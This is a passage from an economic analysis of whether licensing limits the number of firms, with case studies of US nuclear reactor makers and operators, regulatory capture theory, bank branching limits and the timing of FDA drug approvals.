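| Winning approval for a new chemical entity | 23 (1967–71) | about 30 (2025 alone) |

The number of companies doing research has grown fastest. These companies need no approval of their own if they sell the rights to their drugs early. The number of companies holding an approved drug grew by roughly half in about 33 years. The expense of approval limits this second group most directly, although acquisitions and mergers also removed some of these companies.

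Developing drugs and selling them are often separate businesses. Of the 1,757 small companies that the IQVIA Institute identified as having had a drug in development since 2014, only 310 had any sales. Other companies sell drugs but do little or no research. *An overview of FDA-approved new molecular entities* found that such companies controlled a growing number of approved drugs, especially after 2000, and that a handful of companies controlled two-thirds of all the new drugs ever approved. They could acquire drugs they had not developed because a drug's approval can be transferred to its new owner.

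## Reactor makers and nuclear plant operators

A reactor maker needs a plant operator that will apply for a licence, spend billions of dollars and wait years for the first electricity. The number of reactor makers therefore depends on operators' orders as well as on licensing, and American orders almost stopped after 1975. A small drug company depends less on its customers, because it can sell an unfinished drug and leave the expensive trials to the buyer.

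### Permits, licences and design approvals

No American company could own a nuclear power plant until 1954, when licensing replaced a complete ban on private entry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had given the federal government a monopoly on materials such as enriched uranium, made nuclear research secret by default and ruled out patents. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the research to companies, allowed patents and let the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, license private plants. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the Department of Energy, describes these changes as necessary for a private industry.

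Under the original procedure, an operator needs a construction permit before it builds a plant and a separate operating licence before it runs the plant. The regulator can therefore demand changes after the operator has spent most of the money.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in the mid-1970s, later added a second procedure. A maker can have its design certified before it has a customer. An operator can apply for a combined licence, which according to the NRC allows it to build a plant at one site and, under specified conditions, run it. The licence lasts 40 years, and the operator can renew it for another 20.

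Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing is a fitness test. It covers the applicant's qualifications, the safety of the design and the effect on the environment, and sets no limit on the number of makers or operators. Electricity law, however, limited who could become an operator. Utilities had regional monopolies, so independent power companies bought no nuclear plants during the main period of construction.

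### From fourteen makers to four

Gillespie and colleagues list 14 American companies that tried to become reactor makers. Eight worked on actual reactors, and the other six proposed designs without success. The list is approximate, since it leaves out ACF Industries, which had a plant under construction in the late 1950s, and counts General Atomics separately from General Dynamics, its owner at the time.

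Several companies gave up early. The American Nuclear Society's *Consolidation* (2017) reports that between 1958 and 1960, AMF dropped its plans for power reactors and Allis-Chalmers bought ACF's nuclear business. In 1959, Combustion Engineering agreed to buy General Nuclear Engineering, founded by Walter Zinn, who had run the government's Argonne laboratory. The merger removed one company, but Zinn's team helped Combustion Engineering grow from a parts supplier into a reactor maker that competed for decades.

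Licensing is unlikely to have caused these exits, because regulatory costs were much lower than in later decades and the AEC wanted more reactors. The American Nuclear Society attributes the exits to money, saying that only large companies could invest for years without a return. In terms of the free-entry model, the technical part of the fixed cost was already high, and there were hardly any sales to pay for it.

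The government's choice of technology also affected which makers survived. From 1955, the AEC helped utilities build demonstration plants with several kinds of reactor. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, had an advantage because Westinghouse had already developed one for submarines. The alternatives did badly. The sodium-graphite reactor at Hallam, Nebraska, had equipment failures, the organic-cooled reactor at Piqua, Ohio, took two years to start after its completion, and part of the core of the Fermi fast breeder near Detroit melted in 1966.

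The AEC then concentrated on light-water reactors. Economists call this technological lock-in, where an early lead attracts so much money and experience that other technologies struggle to catch up. It hurt companies whose expertise was in other designs, but new makers could still adopt the light-water design. Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox both sold reactors based on Westinghouse's version.

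Fixed-price contracts gave the two largest makers another advantage. In 1963, General Electric (GE) offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey at a fixed price and pay for any cost overrun itself. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. The two companies lost heavily on 14 such "turnkey" plants and stopped offering the contracts in mid-1966. But the contracts had made nuclear power look cheap and safe to buy, and utilities ordered another 44 plants without a fixed price in the next year and a half.

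Few other companies could have absorbed these losses. GE and Westinghouse kept their lead, and their reactors made up about 80% of American nuclear capacity in 2016. But Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering won orders soon after the fixed-price offers ended, so the losses did not keep out all other reactor makers.

The largest makers also had no clear cost advantage. Plants finished before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost an average of $1,363 per kilowatt with a GE reactor, $1,454 with a Westinghouse reactor and $1,369 with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, in 2010 dollars and excluding interest.

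### Why orders stopped

Utilities bought nuclear plants much faster than they could learn what the plants cost. They had ordered 70 gigawatts (GW) of capacity before the first full-scale commercial plants started up. A large reactor produced about 1 GW at the time. They ordered another 222 GW in the 12 years after the first private order in 1963. Utilities placed only nine orders after 1975 and cancelled all of them. Vine (2011), in *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*, counts about 120 cancelled reactors in total.

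Much of the explanation is that electricity use grew more slowly. Gillespie and colleagues put average growth at 7.4% a year before the 1973 oil embargo and 2.9% after 1975. If a country has 500 GW of power plants, roughly the American total in the mid-1970s, and capacity must keep pace with demand, it needs 37 GW of new plants a year at 7.4% growth. Orders for 222 GW of nuclear plants would then cover six years of growth. At 2.9%, the country needs only 14.5 GW a year, and the same orders would cover 15 years even if nobody built a coal or gas plant. Utilities would have had good reason to cancel many reactors under any licensing rules.

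Total generating capacity also grew more slowly, as we would expect if demand was responsible. But demand can't explain everything, because its growth recovered in 1977 and 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, and nuclear orders did not. In 2002, American companies were again building plants on a large scale, but they preferred gas. They added more than 64 GW of gas-fired capacity that year, about six times the nuclear capacity added in 1974, the best year for nuclear.

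Cost is the most obvious reason. Plants finished after 1975 took on average more than twice as long to build as earlier ones, and those finished after 1985 cost more than three times as much as those finished before. Many utilities also had little experience with such projects, and about half of those that invested in nuclear power bought only one reactor.

Congress created the NRC in 1974, just before reactor orders largely stopped, so the agency's stricter approach could have contributed to the stop. Three Mile Island happened about four years after orders had largely stopped, so the safety rules that followed it cannot have been the cause. Those rules also applied to plants already under construction, which made those plants more expensive and probably led to some of the later cancellations.

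### How much did safety rules add to the cost?

Licensing could have reduced orders by making plants too expensive to buy, even if regulators never refused an application. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) used data on 50 years of American construction to look for the sources of the extra cost. MIT's summary, *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, reports that changes in safety regulations could account for some of it. The study also found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one, although we would expect builders to improve with practice.

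According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the study found that 72% of the cost increase in a sample of plants built between 1976 and 1988 came from indirect costs, such as paying engineers and managers, rather than from materials and construction labour. Regulation may have caused some of that 72%, because safety rules can require more engineering, inspections and paperwork. Poor planning also raises indirect costs.

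The containment building, a thick shell that holds in radioactive material after an accident, is a better guide to the role of safety rules because its only purpose is safety. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but according to the study, regulation explains only part of even this increase. In recent projects, workers' productivity was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected, which suggests there were also problems on the building site.

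The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* argues that the effect of regulation is hard to separate from the effects of management and design. In the worst cases, rules changed during construction and builders had to redo finished work. But regulators wrote some rules in response to accidents, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and operators might have voluntarily adopted part of what those rules required.

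Suppose that the cost of a plant tripled and that safety rules caused half of the increase. Without those rules, the cost would still have doubled. Regulation could then have caused makers to lose some orders, but a utility that had budgeted for the original cost would have had a serious problem either way.

### What happened to the four makers

The number of reactor makers did not fall when orders stopped. *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, still counted four. They earned money by supplying fuel and servicing existing plants. But they were closing or converting factories, and the closures already announced had cut the country's capacity to supply nuclear plants by two-thirds. This fits the earlier point that incumbents can stay in a market that no newcomer would enter, because they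 have already paid their fixed cost.

The reactor makers' suppliers had less reason to stay in the nuclear business. Many held an N-stamp, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' quality certificate for nuclear parts. Some states required it, although the NRC did not. Keeping the certificate cost between $25,000 and $150,000 a year, and the number of American companies with one had dropped by 15–20% since 1979. One supplier charged $4,000 for a certified valve that sold for $300 without certification.

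Falling demand can turn a modest certification cost into a serious barrier, even when the rule stays the same. If a certificate costs a valve maker $100,000 a year, it adds $100 to the price of each valve when the company sells 1,000 a year, but $4,000 when it sells 25. The same would be true for a reactor maker that spends a fixed sum on getting a design approved.

The later exits were sales and mergers. The British government's nuclear fuel company bought Westinghouse's nuclear division for $1.1 billion in 1999 and then bought the former Combustion Engineering business, combining two of the four American makers (Stephen Thomas, *Corporate Policies of the Nuclear Vendors*, 2019). Toshiba bought most of the combined company in 2006, and a Canadian investor took it over after it went bankrupt in 2017. GE moved its reactor business into joint ventures with Hitachi. Babcock & Wilcox stopped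 selling large reactors, which left two established American makers.

| Period | American makers | Licensing | New orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | About 14, several leaving | AEC licences, low regulatory cost | Mostly demonstration plants |
| 1963–75 | 4 selling light-water reactors | Rules becoming stricter, NRC created in 1974 | More than 222 GW |
| 1984 | 4 | Further rules after the 1979 accident | None |
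| After 2006 | 2 established makers | Design certification and combined licence available | A few, including 4 Westinghouse reactors |

The number of reactor makers fell most before licensing became strict, and it fell from four to two long after orders had stopped.

### Approved designs that nobody bought

Thomas's account includes four reactor designs that the NRC approved between 1997 and the mid-2010s. American utilities started building only one of them, Westinghouse's AP1000, which suggests that approval was not the main obstacle for reactor makers.

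The other designs failed for lack of buyers. In 1997 the NRC gave a 15-year approval to a boiling-water reactor developed by GE, Hitachi and Toshiba. Toshiba applied to renew the approval in 2010, but withdrew in 2016 because it saw no potential American customers. The NRC also approved Combustion Engineering's System 80+ in 1997 and a newer GE-Hitachi design later, but neither was built in the United States. The French maker Areva stopped its NRC application in 2015 because it expected no American orders.

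Utilities did order four AP1000s, after the federal government paid for some of the design work. The government also guaranteed $8.3 billion in loans for the two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two eventually started up. The owners of the other two, at the Summer plant in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after large overruns and Westinghouse's bankruptcy.

At one point, the NRC was reviewing applications for 28 new reactors, but applicants later suspended or withdrew many of them. Gillespie and colleagues blame the 2009 recession and cheap gas. In estimates for 2015, electricity from a new gas plant cost half as much as electricity from a new nuclear plant.

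This evidence is stronger on the approval itself than on regulation as a whole. An approved design still has to meet the NRC's requirements during construction, and those requirements drive away buyers if they make the plant expensive. The AP1000 review was also slow. Thomas notes that it seemed nearly complete in 2006 but ended only in 2011, after the recession had arrived and gas prices had dropped. A faster review might have brought more orders, though perhaps also more unfinished plants.

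### Makers in other countries

Other countries had their own regulators, so they can be used to check the American explanation. Siemens left the reactor business in Germany, and Britain never developed a lasting reactor maker. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Market Competition in the Nuclear Industry* (2008) attributes the industry's consolidation since the 1980s to generally low demand. It also points to the cost of adapting a design to each country's licensing rules, which no single regulator controls and which may not be worthwhile for a small market.

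New makers did appear in countries that kept building reactors. Nuclear Engineering International listed 12 reactors that had joined its performance tables in the five years up to 2013, and makers in India, China and South Korea had supplied nine of them. The South Korean design was based on Combustion Engineering's technology, and two Chinese companies signed agreements to obtain French technology in the 1990s. Buying a proven design reduces the technical cost of entering the market, and steady orders at home make it easier to recover the remaining cost.

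However, strong demand does not guarantee many makers. Framatome won a dominant position in 1975, when France chose the company's design for a large building programme. By 1990, France had bought 58 reactors of a single basic type. A second maker would have had no buyers, because there was only one customer and it ordered only one type of reactor.

### American operators before and after deregulation

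The number of operators changed differently from the number of makers. About 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants by late 1969. Gillespie and colleagues count 61 that eventually did, including only the majority owner when several companies shared a plant.

| Reactors bought | Utilities |
|---|---|
| One | 31 |
| Two | 13 |
| Three or more | 17 |

The 1984 report counted 59 public and private utilities as principal owners of plants in operation or under construction. The count excludes other companies named on the licences, but it shows that dozens of companies could meet the licensing requirements, many of them with no previous nuclear experience. The number stayed high partly because regional monopolies kept utilities out of one another's areas, much as limits on branching had done with banks.

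From the late 1990s, many US states deregulated their electricity markets, which let independent companies buy power plants and sell the electricity at market prices. Davis and Wolfram (2012) report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to such companies. Three companies came to control one-third of nuclear capacity.

A buyer could take over an existing plant's licence, with the NRC's consent, instead of building and licensing a new plant. The number of licensed reactors therefore stayed about the same while fewer companies came to control them.

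Davis and Wolfram tested whether deregulation and consolidation helped the plants run better, using 40 years of data on individual reactors from before, during and after deregulation. Reactors that stayed with regulated utilities served as the comparison group. Deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down for refuelling and repairs.

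NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011), a summary of an earlier version, gives the increase as 10 percentage points rather than 10%. For a reactor that produces 80% of its maximum output, a 10% increase would bring it to 88%, while a 10-point increase would bring it to 90%.

In the 2011 version of their paper, Davis and Wolfram value the improvement at about $2.5 billion a year. If all of it came from the roughly 50 reactors that changed hands, each would have gained about $50 million a year. That would have given companies a strong reason to buy plants even if licensing had cost nothing.

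Deregulation and consolidation happened together, so the study has trouble separating their effects. Owners that could keep the profit from extra output had a reason to shorten shutdowns even if they owned only one plant. Companies with several reactors could also share specialists and lessons among them. Licensing may have added to this advantage, since some of the work to comply with NRC rules is the same for one reactor as for ten, but the study doesn't measure licensing's effect separately.

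### One operator in France, a short list in China

One company, the state utility EDF, operates all of France's nuclear power plants. This dates from 1946, when France nationalised its electricity industry. The country had no nuclear power then, so safety licensing cannot have caused it. Since 2018, EDF has also owned most of Framatome, the country's reactor maker.

China comes closer to rationing, because the government decides which companies may control a nuclear plant. For years it allowed only three state groups: China National Nuclear Corporation, China General Nuclear and State Power Investment Corporation. Huaneng, a state electricity company, later joined them. Other companies can hold minority stakes, but a private firm cannot take control of a plant just by passing a safety review.

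According to Thomas, the three original groups are also China's three reactor makers. China General Nuclear began as an operator. It took over the Chinese share of the Daya Bay plant, which used imported French reactors, and a year later acquired the technology to supply its own reactors. Large domestic orders supported three makers in China, compared with one in France, but in both countries the government decided which companies could take part.

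The American safety licence never set the number of operators in this way.

### New applicants since 2022

American licensing has recently become faster, and new makers have started to get permits. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the NRC to speed up its reviews. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. One result is Part 53, a new licensing procedure that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026).

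Part 53 is optional, so applicants can still choose either of the two older procedures. Those procedures developed around large light-water reactors, as Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* points out, and could be a poor fit for other designs. Licensing may therefore have reinforced the technological lock-in of the 1960s. Part 53 sets safety standards for any type of reactor and lets developers complete licensing in stages.

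The table lists makers whose designs have recently reached a formal application for a construction permit. The applicant is often the future operator rather than the maker.

| Maker | Applicant | Construction permit | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Power | Kairos Power | Before 2026 | Test reactors, work on the second project began in April 2026 |
| Natura Resources | Abilene Christian University | September 2024 | Research reactor |
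| TerraPower | A TerraPower subsidiary | March 2026 | Commercial plant, under construction |
| GE Vernova Hitachi | Tennessee Valley Authority | September 2026 | Commercial plant, no construction date |
| X-energy | A subsidiary of the chemical company Dow | November 2026 | Commercial plant, no decision to build |
| Holtec | Holtec | Under review | Two commercial reactors |
| NANO Nuclear | University of Illinois | Applied in March 2026 | Research reactor |

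At least six new makers have reached the application stage, and four of their designs have received a permit. GE Vernova Hitachi is not a new entrant because it continues GE's old business. Only two new makers, TerraPower and X-energy, have permits for commercial plants.

More companies may follow. The Exchange Monitor's *Aspiring developers of advanced reactors line up to seek NRC approval* describes several in early talks with the NRC. The Department of Energy also runs a pilot programme with 11 demonstration reactors, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *US Nuclear Energy Project Tracker Update April 2026*. But early talks and demonstrations cost much less than a commercial plant, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many makers will survive. The industry also had about 14 companies hoping to make reactors in the 1950s.

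### Was the licence the binding obstacle?

An obstacle is binding if removing it alone would let another company enter. Recent permits suggest that the old licensing rules were expensive but possible to satisfy. TerraPower submitted a 14,000-page application in March 2024, after years of preliminary meetings with the NRC. Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026) notes that the company got its permit under the original two-step procedure, before the NRC had finished its rules under the ADVANCE Act.

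The technical review of TerraPower's application took less than 18 months, nine months less than planned, although the permit came two years after the application. POWER Magazine's *A Historic First* (2026) adds that the permit does not approve the final design. TerraPower expects to finish building by early 2031 and will then need an operating licence, so it still faces the risk of late changes.

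We cannot tell from TerraPower's experience how many companies have decided not to apply because of the cost. The reviews also became faster while political pressure was strong, so they might have been slower under the same rules a few years earlier.

A better test is whether permit holders go on to build. The Tennessee Valley Authority had not announced a construction start date when T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor* reported its permit. Dow will consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*, and says it will weigh "competitiveness, execution readiness, and capital affordability" before deciding whether to build. Cost may still hold back both projects now that they have construction permits.

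Public money also makes it hard to attribute the new applications to easier licensing. The Department of Energy selected the Tennessee Valley Authority and Holtec for up to $400 million each, according to The Western Journal's *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer* (2026). Electricity demand is rising again too, partly because of AI data centres. Easier licensing, public money and rising demand could each have brought in new companies on their own.

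Whether a licence keeps makers out can also depend on demand. In the free-entry model, suppose developing a reactor has a technical cost of 1 and licensing adds 0.5. If demand is weak, so that (a − c)/√b is 1.5, the formula gives 0.2 firms with the licence and 0.5 without it, so no maker enters in either case. If demand recovers until (a − c)/√b is 2.2, the formula gives 0.8 firms with the licence and 1.2 without it, so the licence keeps out a maker that would otherwise enter.

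For most of the period since 1975, a lack of orders seems to have limited the number of reactor makers in the American market more than licensing did. Makers held approvals they could not use, and cheaper approval alone would probably not have brought in many more. Safety rules still mattered because they affected construction costs, though how much is uncertain. If demand continues to recover, licensing costs could keep out more makers in the coming decade than they did when there were no orders.

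## Incumbent influence on licensing authorities

High costs, long delays and need tests can keep firms out even when officials are impartial. Incumbents may also press officials to use these obstacles against newcomers, and many economists have assumed that they succeed.

### Why an industry might want to be licensed

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests. An industry offers politicians votes and money in return for the use of the state's power to compel. The firms have a great deal at stake, but each customer who pays for this loses too little to have a reason to study the matter.

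Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because a cash subsidy would attract new firms that share it. In the free-entry model with a fixed cost of F = 1 and (a − c)/√b = 10, there are nine firms and none earns more than its fixed cost. If the government pays each firm 0.75, F falls to 0.25 and the number of firms rises to 19, again with no extra profit. If the government instead allows only three firms, each earns 5.25 after its fixed cost.

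Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a new major airline since its creation in 1938. Regulators received more than 5,000 applications a year for new trucking certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while their freight grew. Citing Peltzman's work, Stigler also said that the need test for banks had reduced entry by 60%.

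These examples are good evidence that regulators restricted entry, but weaker evidence that the industries brought this about. Stigler's most detailed test concerned state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks on short routes. The limits were stricter in states with shorter rail journeys, where trucks threatened railways more, and looser in states where many farmers owned trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

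States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as we would expect if officials wanted to protect the roads. Both public and private reasons therefore seem to have mattered. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers, gave weak results, with more than half of the estimates statistically insignificant.

Later events also count against the strongest version of the theory. Much of this kind of regulation disappeared in the 1970s and early 1980s, including in trucking and airlines, according to an article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. That loss of protection is hard to explain if these industries controlled their regulators. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* offered a more moderate version, in which the cost of using the political process limits how much even the dominant group can gain.

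### Telling influence from side effects

Stigler recommended inferring the purpose of a regulation from its effects. By that reasoning, if incumbents benefit from a regulation, they probably obtained it for that benefit. But a costly safety standard can protect incumbents from new rivals even if they opposed it.

Incumbents' later support for a standard doesn't prove much. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi on a US limit on cotton dust in factories. Once the large textile firms had paid for the equipment, they stopped asking for changes to the rule, because the same expense now kept newcomers out.

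A better test is whether an authority's decisions favour incumbents more than its public purpose can explain. To apply it, we have to estimate what an impartial authority would have decided, which is easier in some industries than in others.

### Small banks and the limits on branching

Banks influenced their own regulation, but the most powerful ones were often small. According to White (1982), in *The Political Economy of Banking Regulation, 1864–1933*, state and federal regulators competed for banks to supervise by loosening their rules. They kept some restrictions that unit banks wanted, because these single-office banks were the industry's strongest political group.

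A state could attract banks by offering deposit insurance. Kansas set up a voluntary scheme for state-chartered banks in 1909. *The Political Economy of Branching Restrictions and Deposit Insurance* (Economides, Hubbard and Palia, 1996) reports that the number of state banks rose by 96 between 1908 and 1910, while the number of national banks fell by three. State banks had already been growing faster, so insurance probably explains only part of the difference.

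Economides and his co-authors examined whether small banks influenced the vote on the McFadden Act of 1927. The Act let national banks open branches only in their home city, and only if state law permitted branching. It also required banks joining the national system or the Federal Reserve to give up any branches they had opened after the Act. The House of Representatives passed the Act by 293 votes to 90.

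Small banks with little capital had the most to fear from branching. A bank with offices in many towns can survive a bad harvest in one of them, so depositors might prefer it to a weak local bank. If small banks influenced Congress, states with poorly capitalised state banks should have given the Act more support. Economides and colleagues found this pattern, even after controlling for the share of Republicans among each state's representatives. In the simplest version of their model, a capital ratio 3 percentage points lower among state banks is associated with about 37 percentage points more support.

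An effect that large calls for some caution. In the same version, the capital of national banks has an effect almost as large in the opposite direction, though that result depends on just two states, Connecticut and Rhode Island. Representatives of states where more banks had branches did not vote clearly differently from others, although we would expect them to oppose the Act. The Act also allowed some new branches while forbidding others, so a vote for it was not simply a vote against branching.

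The case that incumbent banks influenced branching limits is still strong, because it is hard to find a public purpose for the limits. They made bank failures more likely, and Economides and colleagues add that modern theories of banking suggest no benefit from preventing banks from spreading their risks.

Kroszner and Strahan argue that the spread of cash machines from the early 1970s made local protection less valuable to small banks, which then fought less hard to keep the limits. If the limits had existed for the public's benefit, their survival should have depended little on how much small banks valued them.

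In banking, incumbent influence raised the number of firms. Small banks wanted protection from large ones, and limits on branching kept thousands of small banks in business. Stigler had noticed that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, for example, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest received only 3.8%. Incumbents therefore reduce the number of firms only if the ones with political power would gain from having fewer.

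The 1935 need test is harder to judge, because an impartial official could also have favoured it after so many bank failures. Existing banks lobbied against new charters, but their opposition evidently didn't stop James Saxon, a Comptroller who disagreed with them, from granting charters.

### Why the FDA might favour companies it knows

Large drug companies tend to get their drugs approved faster than small ones. The economist Mary Olson found this for drugs approved between 1990 and 1992, and a government audit in 1995 found that companies with more applications had shorter reviews. Stigler's method would lead us to suspect capture, but Carpenter, a political scientist, showed with a mathematical model that an impartial regulator could produce the same pattern.

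In the model, the regulator learns from trials how dangerous a drug is. The harm it has observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is random variation and σ is the size of that variation. Approving a dangerous drug damages the regulator's reputation for good, even if it later withdraws the drug. It therefore has a reason to wait as long as further trials might change its estimate of μ. As the estimate becomes more reliable, there is less to gain from waiting, and the regulator will approve a drug with a somewhat higher estimated danger.

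The regulator is uncertain about both the drug and the company. If V is its total uncertainty at the start, measured as a variance, then after t years of trials the uncertainty is

1 / (1/V + t/σ²)

Suppose the variance between drugs, the variance between companies and σ² are all 1. V is then 2 for a newcomer. In Carpenter's formula, nine approved drugs reduce the uncertainty about a company from 1 to 0.1, so V is 1.1 for an established company with that record. After one year of trials, the regulator's uncertainty about the newcomer's drug is 0.67. The regulator reaches the same level of uncertainty about the established company's drug after about seven months, five months sooner, even if the two drugs are equally safe.

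An established company can keep some of this advantage even if its safety record is worse than average. The regulator starts with a less favourable estimate of the company's drug, but is more confident in that estimate. If the record is only slightly worse than average, the greater confidence can outweigh the less favourable estimate.

The model also gives an advantage to the first drug that treats a disease. Patients with no treatment press the regulator for a quick decision. Once a drug is available, this pressure falls, so later drugs wait longer even if they are better. This helps large companies to the extent that they are usually first to enter a new market. Delay also hurts small companies more, because they may run out of money or lose investors while they wait.

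### Tests of the two explanations

*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* tested these explanations on 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Familiarity and early entry accounted for up to 70% of the large companies' advantage, and familiarity alone for 30–55%. The familiarity effect grew when companies merged. The study found no consistent support for political influence. But at least 30% of the advantage remains unexplained, and political influence is hard to measure, so it could still have played a part.

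In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, Carpenter, Moffitt, Moore and colleagues (2010) studied 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. They ranked the drugs for each disease by order of entry and took the logarithm of the rank, so that going from first to second counts as much as going from fifth to tenth. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure added 3.6 months to the expected approval time.

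This advantage depended much more on the disease than on which company applied. That fits pressure from patients better than capture, because an advantage won by lobbying should have varied by company. Carpenter was testing his own theory, so independent confirmation would be valuable, but the pattern held across many parts of the data.

These results suggest that something other than influence explains most of the large companies' advantage. A regulator that moves faster when it has better information, or when patients have no other treatment, is doing what the public would want. Newcomers still wait longer, so eliminating lobbying would not put them on equal terms.

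The delay probably has little effect on the number of companies, because 3.6 months is short compared with the eight years it took to develop a drug in the early 1970s. But the 2010 study covers only drugs that won approval, so it can't detect companies that gave up. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, modelled wrong decisions as well as slow ones. In their model, when companies test their drugs only briefly, wrongful rejections fall mainly on small companies and wrongful approvals go more often to large ones, although the reverse can also occur.

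A regulator may also find large companies easier to deal with. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) notes that a drug company with many future products has a strong reason to behave well with the FDA, because its profits depend on later approvals. He also suggests that approval regulation may be more feasible with few producers, since the regulator has to observe their experiments. Officials could therefore come to prefer a concentrated industry without any pressure from incumbents.

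### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) seemed especially vulnerable to industry capture because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics accused it of neglecting safety to avoid holding the industry back. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Licensing went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while research and promotion went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

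An agency that promotes an industry has little reason to keep firms out of it. If the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was too lenient on safety, that would have made entry cheaper for every firm. Even the AEC's decision to concentrate on light-water reactors, which favoured the two largest makers, did not keep two others out of the market.

Utilities placed most of their reactor orders under the AEC and hardly any under the NRC, which partly explains why the industry shrank despite the AEC's friendliness to it. The decline is therefore poor evidence about whether the AEC was captured. Its timing is also poor evidence that separating promotion from regulation caused the decline, because growth in electricity demand slowed at about the same time.

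A friendly regulator also controls only part of what an industry needs. The AEC could issue licences, but it couldn't make utilities buy reactors or keep construction costs down. It also had to answer to outsiders. In the 1971 Calvert Cliffs case, about a plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had not properly considered the environmental effects of nuclear plants. The AEC had to revise its procedures, which delayed licences. Stigler himself listed intervention by powerful outsiders among the limits on what an industry can get from regulation.

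The stricter safety rules of the 1970s don't look like a favour to incumbents either. A bank gains when a need test keeps out a rival, because customers in the town still need a bank, but a reactor maker gains much less from costly rules if they lead utilities to build coal or gas plants instead. The rules also raised the cost of the four makers' own reactors, whereas we would expect a regulator they controlled to keep out new designs and leave theirs cheap to build.

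### Do regulation and lobbying reduce entry in general?

Studies of many industries at once could show whether incumbent influence is a widespread problem, but two of the best known disagree. Gutiérrez and Philippon's *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019) compares entry across American industries over about 40 years with Tobin's Q, the market value of firms divided by the cost of replacing their assets. A high Q suggests that investing in an industry is profitable, so it should attract new firms. It did until the late 1990s, but afterwards the relationship disappeared.

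Gutiérrez and Philippon concluded that lobbying and regulation explained the change in entry better than the possibility that technology had made large firms more efficient and so discouraged new ones. Increases in regulation were associated with less entry and slower growth among small firms relative to large ones, especially in industries that spent heavily on lobbying.

*Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) found that federal regulation had little or no effect on the decline in new firms and in the rate at which jobs are created and destroyed. It measured regulation with RegData, a database built by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and estimating which industries each passage concerns.

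The two papers partly measure different things. Goldschlag and Tabarrok looked at the overall decline, while Gutiérrez and Philippon compared small firms with large ones and asked whether entrants still responded to profits. Regulation could shift business from small firms to large ones without explaining much of the economy-wide decline. Its effect could also be concentrated in industries with heavy lobbying, and an average across all industries would then not show it.

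Counting words is also a rough way to measure regulation. A sentence that forbids anyone to operate without a licence may keep out more firms than a hundred pages on labelling, but it adds far less to the count. The count also omits state rules, including many licences. Errors like these make a real effect harder to find, which weakens Goldschlag and Tabarrok's negative result.

Gutiérrez and Philippon's result has a different weakness. Firms may lobby more when their industry is already in trouble or when they expect new rules, so lobbying and weak entry could occur together without one causing the other. Neither paper isolates the effect of entry licences, so the evidence from banks and drugs is more useful here.

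*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses data on employees' occupations to estimate how much of their work was regulatory compliance. By this estimate, compliance made up 1.34% of the average firm's wage bill in 2002–2014. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at both smaller and larger ones.

If compliance were purely a fixed cost, the smallest workplaces would have the highest compliance share. Exemptions for small firms may be one reason they don't. This pattern would protect the largest firms mainly from medium-sized rivals trying to grow. But the estimate covers only existing firms, so it misses any that regulation stopped from opening, and it leaves out payments to outside lawyers and consultants.

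### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

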